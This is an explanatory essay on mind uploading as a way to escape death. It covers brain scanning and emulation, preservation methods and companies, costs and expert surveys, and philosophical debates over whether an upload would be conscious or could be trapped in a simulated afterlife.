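# Mind uploading as an escape from death, and the risk of being trapped in a simulated afterlife

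## What is mind uploading, and how could it defeat death?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. It would involve scanning the person's brain in great detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a faithful enough model will behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. The resulting mind is called an "upload", whether or not it is the original person. Nobody has uploaded a human being. As of September 2025, attempts to model whole mouse and human brains were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

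Much of the interest in mind uploading comes from people who want to avoid death. A brain lasts about as long as its body, but an uploaded mind would be stored as computer files, which last as long as someone keeps copying them. Some advocates imagine a digital afterlife, a simulated world where uploads of dead people go on living. Others find this frightening because a mind that runs on somebody else's machine may have no way to leave.

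### From a brain to a running program

The usual proposal begins with preserving the brain at or near the moment of death, by fixing it with chemicals or freezing it, so that someone can read or repair its structure later. The scanner therefore does not have to exist yet when the person dies.

The next step is scanning, which in most versions destroys the brain. Most methods fine enough to show synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to each other, cannot image a large volume, so a machine has to cut the tissue into thin slices and image them one by one. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. The consensus at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's study was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain has a volume of a little over a litre, or roughly 10²¹ blocks of that size.

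Software then has to turn the pictures into an inventory by lining up the slices, removing noise, tracing every fibre, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating how each part behaves. The last step is the hard one because researchers still cannot reliably infer what a piece of brain does from what it looks like. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a step before the scan, in which researchers record the brain's activity while the person is alive so that modellers can tune and check the model. A person whose brain reaches the laboratory only after death will have left no such recording, or a very sparse one. Modellers would then have to infer function from structure, probably using rules learned from small animals in which researchers can measure both.

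The finished model also needs a body to receive the signals it sends to muscles and to supply sensations in return. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Sandberg and Bostrom describe both a simulated body in a virtual world and a physical one, such as a robot, linked to a computer that may be elsewhere. Management software for the whole system allocates computing power, makes backups and handles security. Whoever controls that software controls what the upload sees, how fast it thinks and how many copies of it exist.

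The builders would not need to understand how the brain produces thought. They need the parts, the connections and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and the rest should emerge when the model runs. This assumes scale separation, which means that at some level of detail the finer workings stop mattering and a modeller can replace them with a summary. Sandberg and Bostrom give fluid turbulence as an example of a system that has no such level, and if brains have none either, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The right level of detail for a brain is still an open question. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that it lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, while two thought that early emulations might have to go down to the states of protein complexes.

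### Why a chatbot is not an upload

"Whole brain emulation" is the technical name for the kind of model that uploading requires, and the word "emulation" carries a specific meaning. Take a system with state x(t) that receives input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces output by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, *simulates* the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the two systems' states are matched one-to-one, so that it produces those outputs through the same internal process. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

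A chatbot trained on a dead person's messages fails this test, however convincing it is. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

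Better records would narrow the gap but not close it. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a recording of everything a person saw and did over a lifetime would take less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. Most of that recording would describe the person's surroundings. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, scattered among 10²² possible connections between pairs of neurons. If the wiring followed no pattern, just listing which connections exist would take more than ten times as many bits as the recording.

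### Destructive, gradual and nondestructive uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) sorts the proposals by what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain, as in the slicing method above. Many people expect this kind to become feasible first.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part while the person keeps thinking. The best-known version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient. It writes a program that models a clump of about 100 neurons, then wires the program in so that it receives the same inputs as the clump. The patient presses a button to switch back and forth between the living neurons and the program. If there is no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the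 next. By the end, programs have replaced the whole brain without interrupting the patient's train of thought. Chalmers describes a variant in which tiny devices each learn to imitate a single neuron and then replace it.

Gradual uploading destroys the brain as thoroughly as slicing does, but it is attractive because there is no moment at which the person stops. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that it could be the first method of uploading, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly, and anyone with such equipment could more easily scan a brain by taking it apart.

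Nondestructive uploading scans the brain and leaves it intact, which is physically difficult. A living brain moves with every heartbeat (by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats), and the diffusion of water in the tissue limits magnetic resonance imaging to a resolution of about 7.7 micrometres, over a thousand times too coarse for uploading. Very small machines inside the brain might get round these problems, but nobody can yet estimate whether they would work. Nondestructive uploading would also be an odd way to escape death, because the original person would be as mortal as before while the upload lived a separate life. Philosophers call this branching, where one person gives rise to two or more later people, each continuous with the original.

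### When is a person gone?

Uploading can rescue the dead only if they still exist in some sense. By one standard definition, which *The Definition of Death* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a human being dies when the body irreversibly stops working as an integrated whole. But what counts as irreversible can change. Doctors can now often restart a stopped heart, which used to be impossible.

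In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle published a criterion for death meant to hold however far medicine advances, and he restates it in *Information-Theoretic Death*. By this criterion, a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are too damaged for anyone to recover them, even in principle. Someone who has been declared legally dead may therefore not be dead yet. Merkle compares this to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the data are still on the disk, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its memory intact. The data would be lost if someone burned the disk and stirred the ashes, and cremation destroys the information in a brain in the same way.

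Merkle argues that information-theoretic death comes at least several hours after the heart stops, because the brain's synapses and neurons remain identifiable for that long. This is decent evidence that the brain's gross wiring survives, but weaker evidence that the person does, since nobody yet knows which details of a synapse a faithful model would need. Doctors also can't test for information-theoretic death, except in obvious cases such as cremation, because it depends on what the laws of physics would allow someone to recover, and no existing instrument comes near that limit.

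The criterion also relies on a disputed philosophical position. Merkle reasons that the brain is a physical object of limited size, that a finite number of bits can describe any such object, and that a digital description can therefore capture a mind as a file captures a piece of music. If he is right, the information needed to rebuild someone may survive after their heart stops. It would still be unclear whether running that information on a computer would bring the person back or only produce somebody very like them. This question is less pressing for the repair of a frozen brain, the case Merkle had in mind in 1992, because the original brain would wake up.

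### Where the hope came from

In 1929, the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that people would replace their brain cells with synthetic ones and so live practically for ever. Robert Ettinger, a Michigan physics and mathematics teacher who had spent years in hospital after being wounded in the Second World War, later proposed freezing people until the technology was available. In 1948 he wrote a story about a man who arranges to be frozen at death and wakes up young and healthy. According to the website Biostasis, Ettinger expected people with better scientific credentials to take up the idea soon. When they did not, he wrote *The Prospect of Immortality*. He circulated a short private version in 1962, and Doubleday published the full book in 1964, according to the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group.

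*Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, by bheater, quotes the opening of Ettinger's case, which joined "one established fact to one reasonable assumption". The fact was that extreme cold preserves the dead indefinitely. The assumption was that medicine, if civilization lasts, will one day repair almost anything, including the damage done by freezing. Ettinger wanted the body back in working order, but uploading took from him the idea of preserving the dead until the necessary technology exists. Merkle wrote in the magazine *Cryonics* (1994) that long storage makes the arrival date of the repair technology noncritical, and that any time in the next few centuries would do. The same is true of the scanner that uploading needs.

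Moravec brought computers into the idea with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He saw uploading as a way to escape death, but also to keep up with intelligent machines. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he worried that long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to far cleverer machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. Many enthusiasts have since relied on his view of the self, which he called pattern identity. It holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly".

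Twenty years later Sandberg and Bostrom, both then at Oxford, turned the idea into a list of engineering problems with milestones. They defined levels of success, from an inventory of the brain's parts up to an "individual brain emulation", which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. They placed a model with conscious experience and a model that continues the original person above that level, but declined to examine either.

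### What would have to go right

So the science could succeed completely without anyone escaping death. Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into two. The first is whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Functionalists think it could be, because they hold that a mind consists in what its parts do, whatever they are made of. The second is whether the upload would be the same person as the one who died. Those who think so usually appeal to psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, character and intention that link a person at one time to a person at another.

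Surviving as an upload would be desirable only if the life were worth living and the upload could end it if that changed. The second condition is specific to uploading, because humans have always died eventually without anyone having to arrange it.

A single saved file can yield many *instances*, each a running copy of the upload, so deleting one may not end the upload's existence. Moravec counted this as a benefit because, with enough copies, "permanent death would be very unlikely". For someone who wants to die, it is an obstacle. An *exit* is an upload's power to end its own existence for good, and an instance that can delete itself does not have an exit if somebody else can start the file again. The philosopher Daniel Story calls the worst outcome the *trap situation*, in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person cannot end it.

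How long such a life would feel depends on the *speed ratio*, the time an upload experiences divided by the time that passes outside. Early uploads might run slower than a living brain if computing power is scarce. Moravec imagined a control that let a mind run a thousand times faster. At that setting, a mind left running for eight hours would experience eleven months.

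## How close is science to preserving and emulating a human brain?

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, not even that of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons, even though researchers have had its wiring diagram, or connectome, since 1986. Preservation is further along. Laboratories can preserve a pig's brain so well that its synapses look intact under an electron microscope, but nobody can yet map a whole brain of that size or turn such a map into a working model.

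### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues list three capabilities that brain emulation requires: recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the connections between neurons in a dead one, and building a computer model that fits both sets of data. The table shows progress on the first two as of September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
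|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times over | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain, in both sexes | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | small samples from patients |

Recording brain activity is the furthest behind. The largest recordings use proteins that make neurons glow when they are active. They usually capture 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch many individual spikes (the electrical pulses neurons use to signal), and they last minutes or hours. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that recording a whole human brain would mean collecting 17.2 trillion data points a second. The best current methods collect about 20 million.

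Mapping a brain's structure is easier to scale up than recording its activity, because dead tissue stays still and a laboratory can take as long as it needs to slice and image it. Researchers will therefore probably map large brains long before they can record their activity, leaving modellers to infer function from structure, which is still an unsolved problem.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, calls the shortage of experimental data a bigger barrier than hardware or algorithms. For example, a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has. But modellers still lack the measurements to set each neuron's parameters, partly because a crawling worm twists too much for anyone to record its whole nervous system.

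On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for calling something a brain emulation. The model must include at least 95% of the neurons (the report itself had 90%), follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types and run on the timescale of spikes. Each neuron must be at least a "point neuron", a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. A model could meet this standard and still be inaccurate. It might also be unable to learn, because the standard does not require connections to change with experience. Schons's own list is stricter and includes learning and the effects of hormones. Anyone hoping to live as an upload would want the stricter list, since a mind that met only the minimum might be unable to form new long-term memories.

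### What a human brain would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the expense is proofreading. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images but sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, so people have to check the tracing. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take more than 40 hours for a mouse neuron. To map a whole mouse brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron, and to map a human brain on the same budget, it would have to fall to one cent.

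Better software has made mapping a mouse brain look affordable. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading one mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Two years later Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Schons now expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars if proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, and the first human one to cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage.

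He suggests that a complete emulation would cost about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could easily come 20 to 50 years later. His cost estimate for the human emulation is lower than the one for the human map alone, so he must be assuming that scanning gets much cheaper first.

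Computing power is less of an obstacle. By Schons's figures, a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, the processors used to run AI systems. A model of a human brain would need about 20,000, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and around 10¹⁹ operations a second. The processors would be idle most of the time while data moved between them.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. It ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the model didn't reproduce any real person's wiring. It also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

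### What the virtual flies can do

The best evidence that a wiring map can produce behaviour comes from a fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little went into it besides the map. Every neuron had the same electrical properties. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* was

w_ij = k · A_ij,

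where A_ij is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and k is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team set by trial and error.

When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the map and set off the feeding response, and the firing patterns roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced grooming. Since the team had tuned almost nothing, the wiring must account for most of these results.

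However, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, learn or court. Feeding and grooming are also innate. Mineault points out that fly brains differ little from fly to fly and that their wiring drives much of the flies' behavior, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. An upload would have to reproduce what one particular person had learned.

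In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual insect following a taste to some food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations from a simulated body to Shiu's model, reads a few of the model's output neurons and converts them into commands such as turning or moving forward. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the simulated legs, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects these controllers. The visual system is active but has little effect on behaviour, and the simulated fly has almost no capacity for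 learning, hunger or hormonal change.

Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington soon showed that a virtual fly's walking proves little. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, said that any random network connected in Eon's way might do the same. Shiu largely accepted the point and said that the fly was "not a full blown copy". The objection applies less to feeding and grooming, which his 2024 model had already reproduced without a body or such training.

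A newer map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, the map covers over 166,000 neurons of a male fly, and its release in September 2026 led hobbyists to connect virtual flies to video games such as Doom. Mineault looked at the code he could find for these demonstrations. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Still, the nerve cord map could let researchers drive a virtual body through the fly's own motor wiring, which Eon's model did not include.

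### Preserving the brain

Conventional cryonics pumps antifreeze through the blood vessels and cools the body to below −130 °C, where the tissue turns to glass instead of ice. The antifreeze draws water out of the neurons and crushes them, which makes their connections hard to trace. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation adds a chemical fixative that binds the proteins in place, so the fine structure survives the antifreeze and the cold. The fixative also stops all brain activity for good. Warming the brain would not restart it, so someone would have to either undo the chemical bonds throughout the tissue or read the structure and build a copy.

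The Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity, offered prizes for preserving whole brains with their synapses intact. A team from the company 21st Century Medicine won the first in 2016 with a rabbit brain and received more than $26,000, according to Fortune (2018). The large-mammal prize was awarded in 2018 for a pig brain. Nobody has shown the same result for a whole human brain, partly for legal reasons. In the original animal work, the researchers started the procedure under deep anaesthesia while the heart was still beating, and doing that to a person would kill them.

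Nectome, a company founded to offer the method to people, originally planned to do this with terminally ill customers, and MIT ended a contract with it in 2018 after the plan became public (Fortune, 2018). Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie write in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) that they know of no country that allows the procedure to begin before the heart stops. Once the heart stops, clots form and can keep the fixative from reaching parts of the brain.

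Nectome worked on this delay from 2018 to 2025. In a 2026 preprint, its researchers describe starting the procedure on pigs after death. According to Hoodline (2026), brains kept their fine structure if the team began within about 14 minutes, but at around 18 minutes the cells had clearly begun to break down. Future Timeline (2026) reported intact membranes and clearly defined synapses in the better samples, but no recovery of brain activity or memory.

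This is strong evidence that the method can work on a large brain after death, but weaker evidence for Nectome's claim that it can preserve every synapse. Nobody can yet trace a whole pig brain, so that claim has to be judged from samples. A dying person's brain is also harder to preserve than a laboratory pig's, because circulation often fails slowly in a natural death and the brain may be badly damaged before a doctor declares the patient dead.

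### What companies sell

Nectome therefore accepts only people whose deaths are planned. Its *Less Dead* (2026) describes a service in which terminally ill people travel to Oregon and use the state's assisted dying law. Staff begin the preservation within 12 minutes of death and later store the whole body at −32 °C. Formally, the customer is donating their body to research. Max Harms, who bought two preservations, gives an early price of $20,000 in *Nectome: All That I Know* (2026). This is a nominal discount of 92%, which implies a full price of about $250,000.

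Customers can refuse particular methods of revival, including destructive uploading, or allow it only after 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it. They can also choose to have the company cremate them if it is about to lose control of their bodies. Somebody afraid of being revived by people who would mistreat them might want that option, although it depends on the company acting in time.

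Other providers still preserve people with cold and antifreeze, usually beginning after a member has died. Such organizations have preserved several hundred people worldwide and signed up thousands more. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Switzerland has the first dedicated whole-body facility in the Schengen Area.

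*MIT Technology Review* covered this market in an October 2026 article on "mind savers", which ChinaTechNews republished as *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026). The article also lists "mindclones", software avatars of a person, as available in unconscious formats.

### From stored memories to a running person

Long-term memories seem to survive when the brain's activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) points out that in some operations, surgeons cool the patient and halt the circulation until the brain is electrically silent, and patients wake with their memories and personalities largely unaffected. Worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after freezing and revival, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), which shares an author with that experiment, notes that nobody has independently repeated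 it. In both cases the original tissue started up again and used its own memories, whereas the builders of an upload would have to extract the memories from outside.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories could be read from a preserved brain. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. Of those who replied, 33 had been invited because they had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 because they were listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the brain's connections and their strengths, only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, even one detailed enough to show individual molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. So a fair number of those who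 think the brain's structure holds memories must be unconvinced that structure alone is enough to read them.

The researchers then asked how likely it was that a brain preserved perfectly with aldehyde would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. For a whole brain emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour, the median was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded from that animal's brain cells. An emulation should need far more information than decoding a few memories, yet the medians of 41% and 40% are almost the same, which suggests that these are rough guesses.

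The same three authors asked 334 US physicians similar questions in October 2025, through an online platform that paid them to take part. For a hypothetical patient whose brain was intact down to the synapses, the physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that it still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. On a more general question, 27.9% called revival plausible and 47.0% implausible. They were more favourable to helping patients who want to try, and 70.7% would allow anticoagulants before death to improve the preservation. If the patient had chosen assisted dying, 44.3% would let the procedure begin before the heart stops, while 28.8% opposed this.

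Both surveys assumed excellent preservation, so neither gives the odds for an actual customer. Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group replied. Physicians have no special expertise in how brains store memories. The authors also have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of abolishing death.

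The neuroscientists' median date for the first human emulation was 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075. They answered before PATHFINDER made proofreading much cheaper, but PATHFINDER did not help with the harder problem of recording. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, is virtually certain that uploading is possible, but he says in Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that it is "probably centuries away". Schons is much more optimistic, though he doubts that AI will dramatically speed up the whole process, because so much of it is slow physical work on tissue.

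Even Schons's date is for emulating a generic human brain. He expects modellers to combine data from many people to fill the gaps in each person's data, so the first emulated human would probably not have any particular person's memories or personality. Preserving a specific person through emulation is a further step, and he gives no date for it.

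## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

Uploading could let someone escape death, or trap them in a simulated afterlife, only if the upload is conscious. A working emulation of a person's brain would answer to their name and remember their wedding, but it might have no experiences. In that case the person would not have escaped death, and nobody would be trapped, because a program that feels nothing cannot suffer.

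An upload could be conscious and still be a new person, so consciousness alone would not mean that the original person had survived. Two people with perfectly matching brains would both be conscious, but Chalmers points out that if you kill one of them, that person still dies.

There is no agreed answer to whether an uploaded mind would be conscious, and consciousness is unusually hard to investigate. A complete physical description of a mouse doesn't seem to reveal what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything, and no instrument can measure consciousness. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists disagree, and Chalmers leans towards their view. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but the same is true of neurons.

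### What functionalists claim

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the most careful statement of the view. A system's functional organization consists of a number of components, the states each can be in, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the rules that produce the outputs. It leaves out what the components are made of. This is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom require of an emulation.

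Two systems are "functional isomorphs" if they have the same organization and are in corresponding states. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. The match has to be detailed enough to capture everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks a match at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

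He means this as a law of nature. People can imagine an unconscious isomorph, just as they can imagine a universe without relativity, but that doesn't show that such an isomorph could exist in this universe. The principle also applies to uploads only if a program can be an isomorph of a brain, which is impossible if neurons do something that no computer can compute.

Many people find the principle hard to believe because it would allow very unusual systems to have minds. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in theory act out the organization of a brain, and he thought it bizarre that this would create a group mind. Chalmers replies that 10¹¹ neurons do create a mind, even though that is equally bizarre.

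### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

To get past this clash of intuitions, Chalmers turns to gradual replacement, with surgeons swapping neurons for silicon chips one at a time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each chip does exactly what the neuron did, so the brain's organization and the person's behaviour never change.
2. At the start the person is conscious. Suppose that at the end, when every neuron is a chip, they are not.
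3. Then at some point their experience either vanished suddenly or gradually faded away.
4. Neither is plausible.
5. So the supposition was wrong, and the silicon brain is conscious.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, one neuron could make the difference between a full conscious life and nothing. Surgeons could switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. By replacing the neuron in stages, they could narrow the difference to a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like that.

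To consider whether consciousness could fade, Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, whose brain is half silicon and who is watching a basketball game. Bright red and yellow shirts now look tepid pink and murky brown to him, and the roar of the crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But Joe's brain has the same organization as before, so he still raves about the bright shirts and complains about the noise. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because conscious beings whose minds are working properly can generally tell what their experiences are like.

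The philosopher John Searle suggested a more frightening possibility, in which the patient realises they are going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this realisation. The remaining neurons are firing as they would have anyway, and the chips are copying the neurons they replaced. A new belief such as "I can't see anything" would have to be unconnected to anything happening in the patient's brain.

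Another thought experiment is about whether a conscious silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original. Suppose it saw blue where the original saw red. Somewhere in the series, replacing no more than a tenth of the brain would have to make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flipped it, the patient's experience of an apple would change between red and blue, but the patient would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this absurd too. If experiences could differ from reports in this way, an upload might be in pain while sincerely describing pleasure.

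### Ways to resist the argument

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. Its first premise assumes a lot. In a 2014 article for the IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher objects that nobody knows what a "perfect" functional copy of a brain would have to include. Engineers can tell which features of a heart matter because they can see whether the blood moves, but they cannot see whether a model brain has experiences. Danaher also suspects that the step about fading assumes functionalism.

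Two other philosophers have pressed that second worry. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the argument is unlikely to persuade people who doubt that silicon can be conscious. They already think an all-silicon brain would wrongly report being conscious, so they have little reason to trust the reports of a half-silicon one. Block objects that Joe's mind isn't working properly if his introspection gets everything wrong. In Block's view, Chalmers can deny this only by defining a malfunction as a change in organization, which is the point in dispute.

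Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a way to avoid both the sudden disappearance and the fading of consciousness. If someone replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, at some stage there would be no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle was standing there, although it would never be a bronze of anybody else. Mogensen suggests that consciousness could go the same way. On this view, halfway through the replacement there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe is having his original vivid experience, but he is definitely not having a dimmer one, so there is never a conscious person who mistakes pink for red.

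This requires two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life evolved from single cells in tiny steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals would be hard to believe. The second is that experience belongs to a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that no part of the pattern produces experience by itself. Otherwise, surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and leave someone who was blind but insisted they could see.

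Mogensen has shown that someone can think consciousness is a kind of brain activity without believing in anyone like Joe, but he has not shown that a silicon brain would be unconscious. The replacement argument still counts in favour of functionalism, because the alternatives all need some extra assumption, but it is too weak to justify risking one's life on uploading.

### Is a simulated mind like a simulated storm?

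Searle's best-known objection is that simulating a mind on a computer doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He was writing in 1980 about understanding, but people often say the same about consciousness. He thought machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that some other chemistry might do what the brain's does. But he claimed that running a program is never enough for understanding. The same program could run on water pipes and valves, and he thought it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing.

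Chalmers answers that simulations keep some properties and lose others. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organization. If consciousness also depends only on organization, a good enough simulation will have it. This answers the analogy, but his reason for thinking consciousness depends only on organization is the argument about replacing neurons with chips, so his answer won't persuade anyone who finds that argument unconvincing.

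*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes the more modest argument that "it's only a simulation" is not an objection by itself, and that critics must name the structure the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. That demand is fair, but critics' failure to meet it would not prove that consciousness is computational.

### Could the hardware make the difference?

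Integrated information theory (IIT) offers one candidate for the missing structure. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi started from what he takes to be the essential features of experience and asked what kind of physical system could have them. He concluded that such a system must generate more information as a whole than its parts generate separately. According to IIT, consciousness depends on how the physical parts affect one another, regardless of the program they are running.

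An ordinary computer scores poorly on this measure. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), it would probably divide into many small pieces with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch had already concluded in *Consciousness* (2014) that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* describes Koch as deeply sceptical of uploading.

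IIT does not require biology, however. It implies that a silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as a human. So if the theory is right, an upload would be conscious only on hardware built this way. The same saved file could produce a conscious instance on one machine and an unconscious one on another. A company that moved its customers to cheaper servers might end their experiences without anyone noticing.

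The replacement argument therefore does not directly cover uploading as most people imagine it. The argument ends with a brain in which a separate chip has replaced each neuron, and a supporter of IIT could accept that such a brain is conscious. A typical upload would be software, with a limited number of processors taking turns to update billions of simulated neurons. Chalmers tries to extend the argument to this case by replacing the neurons with tiny people, then having them take on more than one job each and keep written records, until one person does all the work. He concludes, by the same reasoning about fading consciousness, that even this system, made largely of marks on paper, would have experiences. Some readers will accept this conclusion, while others will take it as a sign of a mistake earlier in the argument.

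IIT also has the strange implication that a simple error-correcting circuit, if large enough, would be vastly more conscious than any human, as Aaronson points out in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal that accepted this implication.

Another criticism, the "unfolding argument", concerns whether IIT can be tested. In principle, engineers could rebuild a network with feedback loops as one without them that gives the same responses. By IIT's measure the first may be conscious and the second is not, yet no outside observation could tell them apart. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) responds that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, whereas the rebuilt system has no experience to check. That may answer the criticism, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to upload, who would have only the system's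 reports to go on.

### Does a mind need a living body?

One biological objection is that neuroscientists pay too much attention to the spikes that neurons send each other and too little to everything else in the brain. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) similarly argues that complex, integrated functions such as consciousness place demands on a system even at fine-grained levels. But as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, one can read this as only limiting which algorithms would work. An upload would then need a more detailed emulation, including hormones and perhaps individual molecules, which would take far more computing power. Perhaps only living tissue can do everything that living tissue does. In that case, as Mogensen notes, Chalmers's principle could be true even though no silicon system could have the functional organization it requires.

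The other kind of objection applies however detailed the emulation is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the fact that an organism must keep working to hold itself together. An organism starts to decay if its metabolism stops, whereas a computer's hardware stays intact if someone cuts the power. An emulation could model every chemical reaction in a cell and still not be keeping itself alive.

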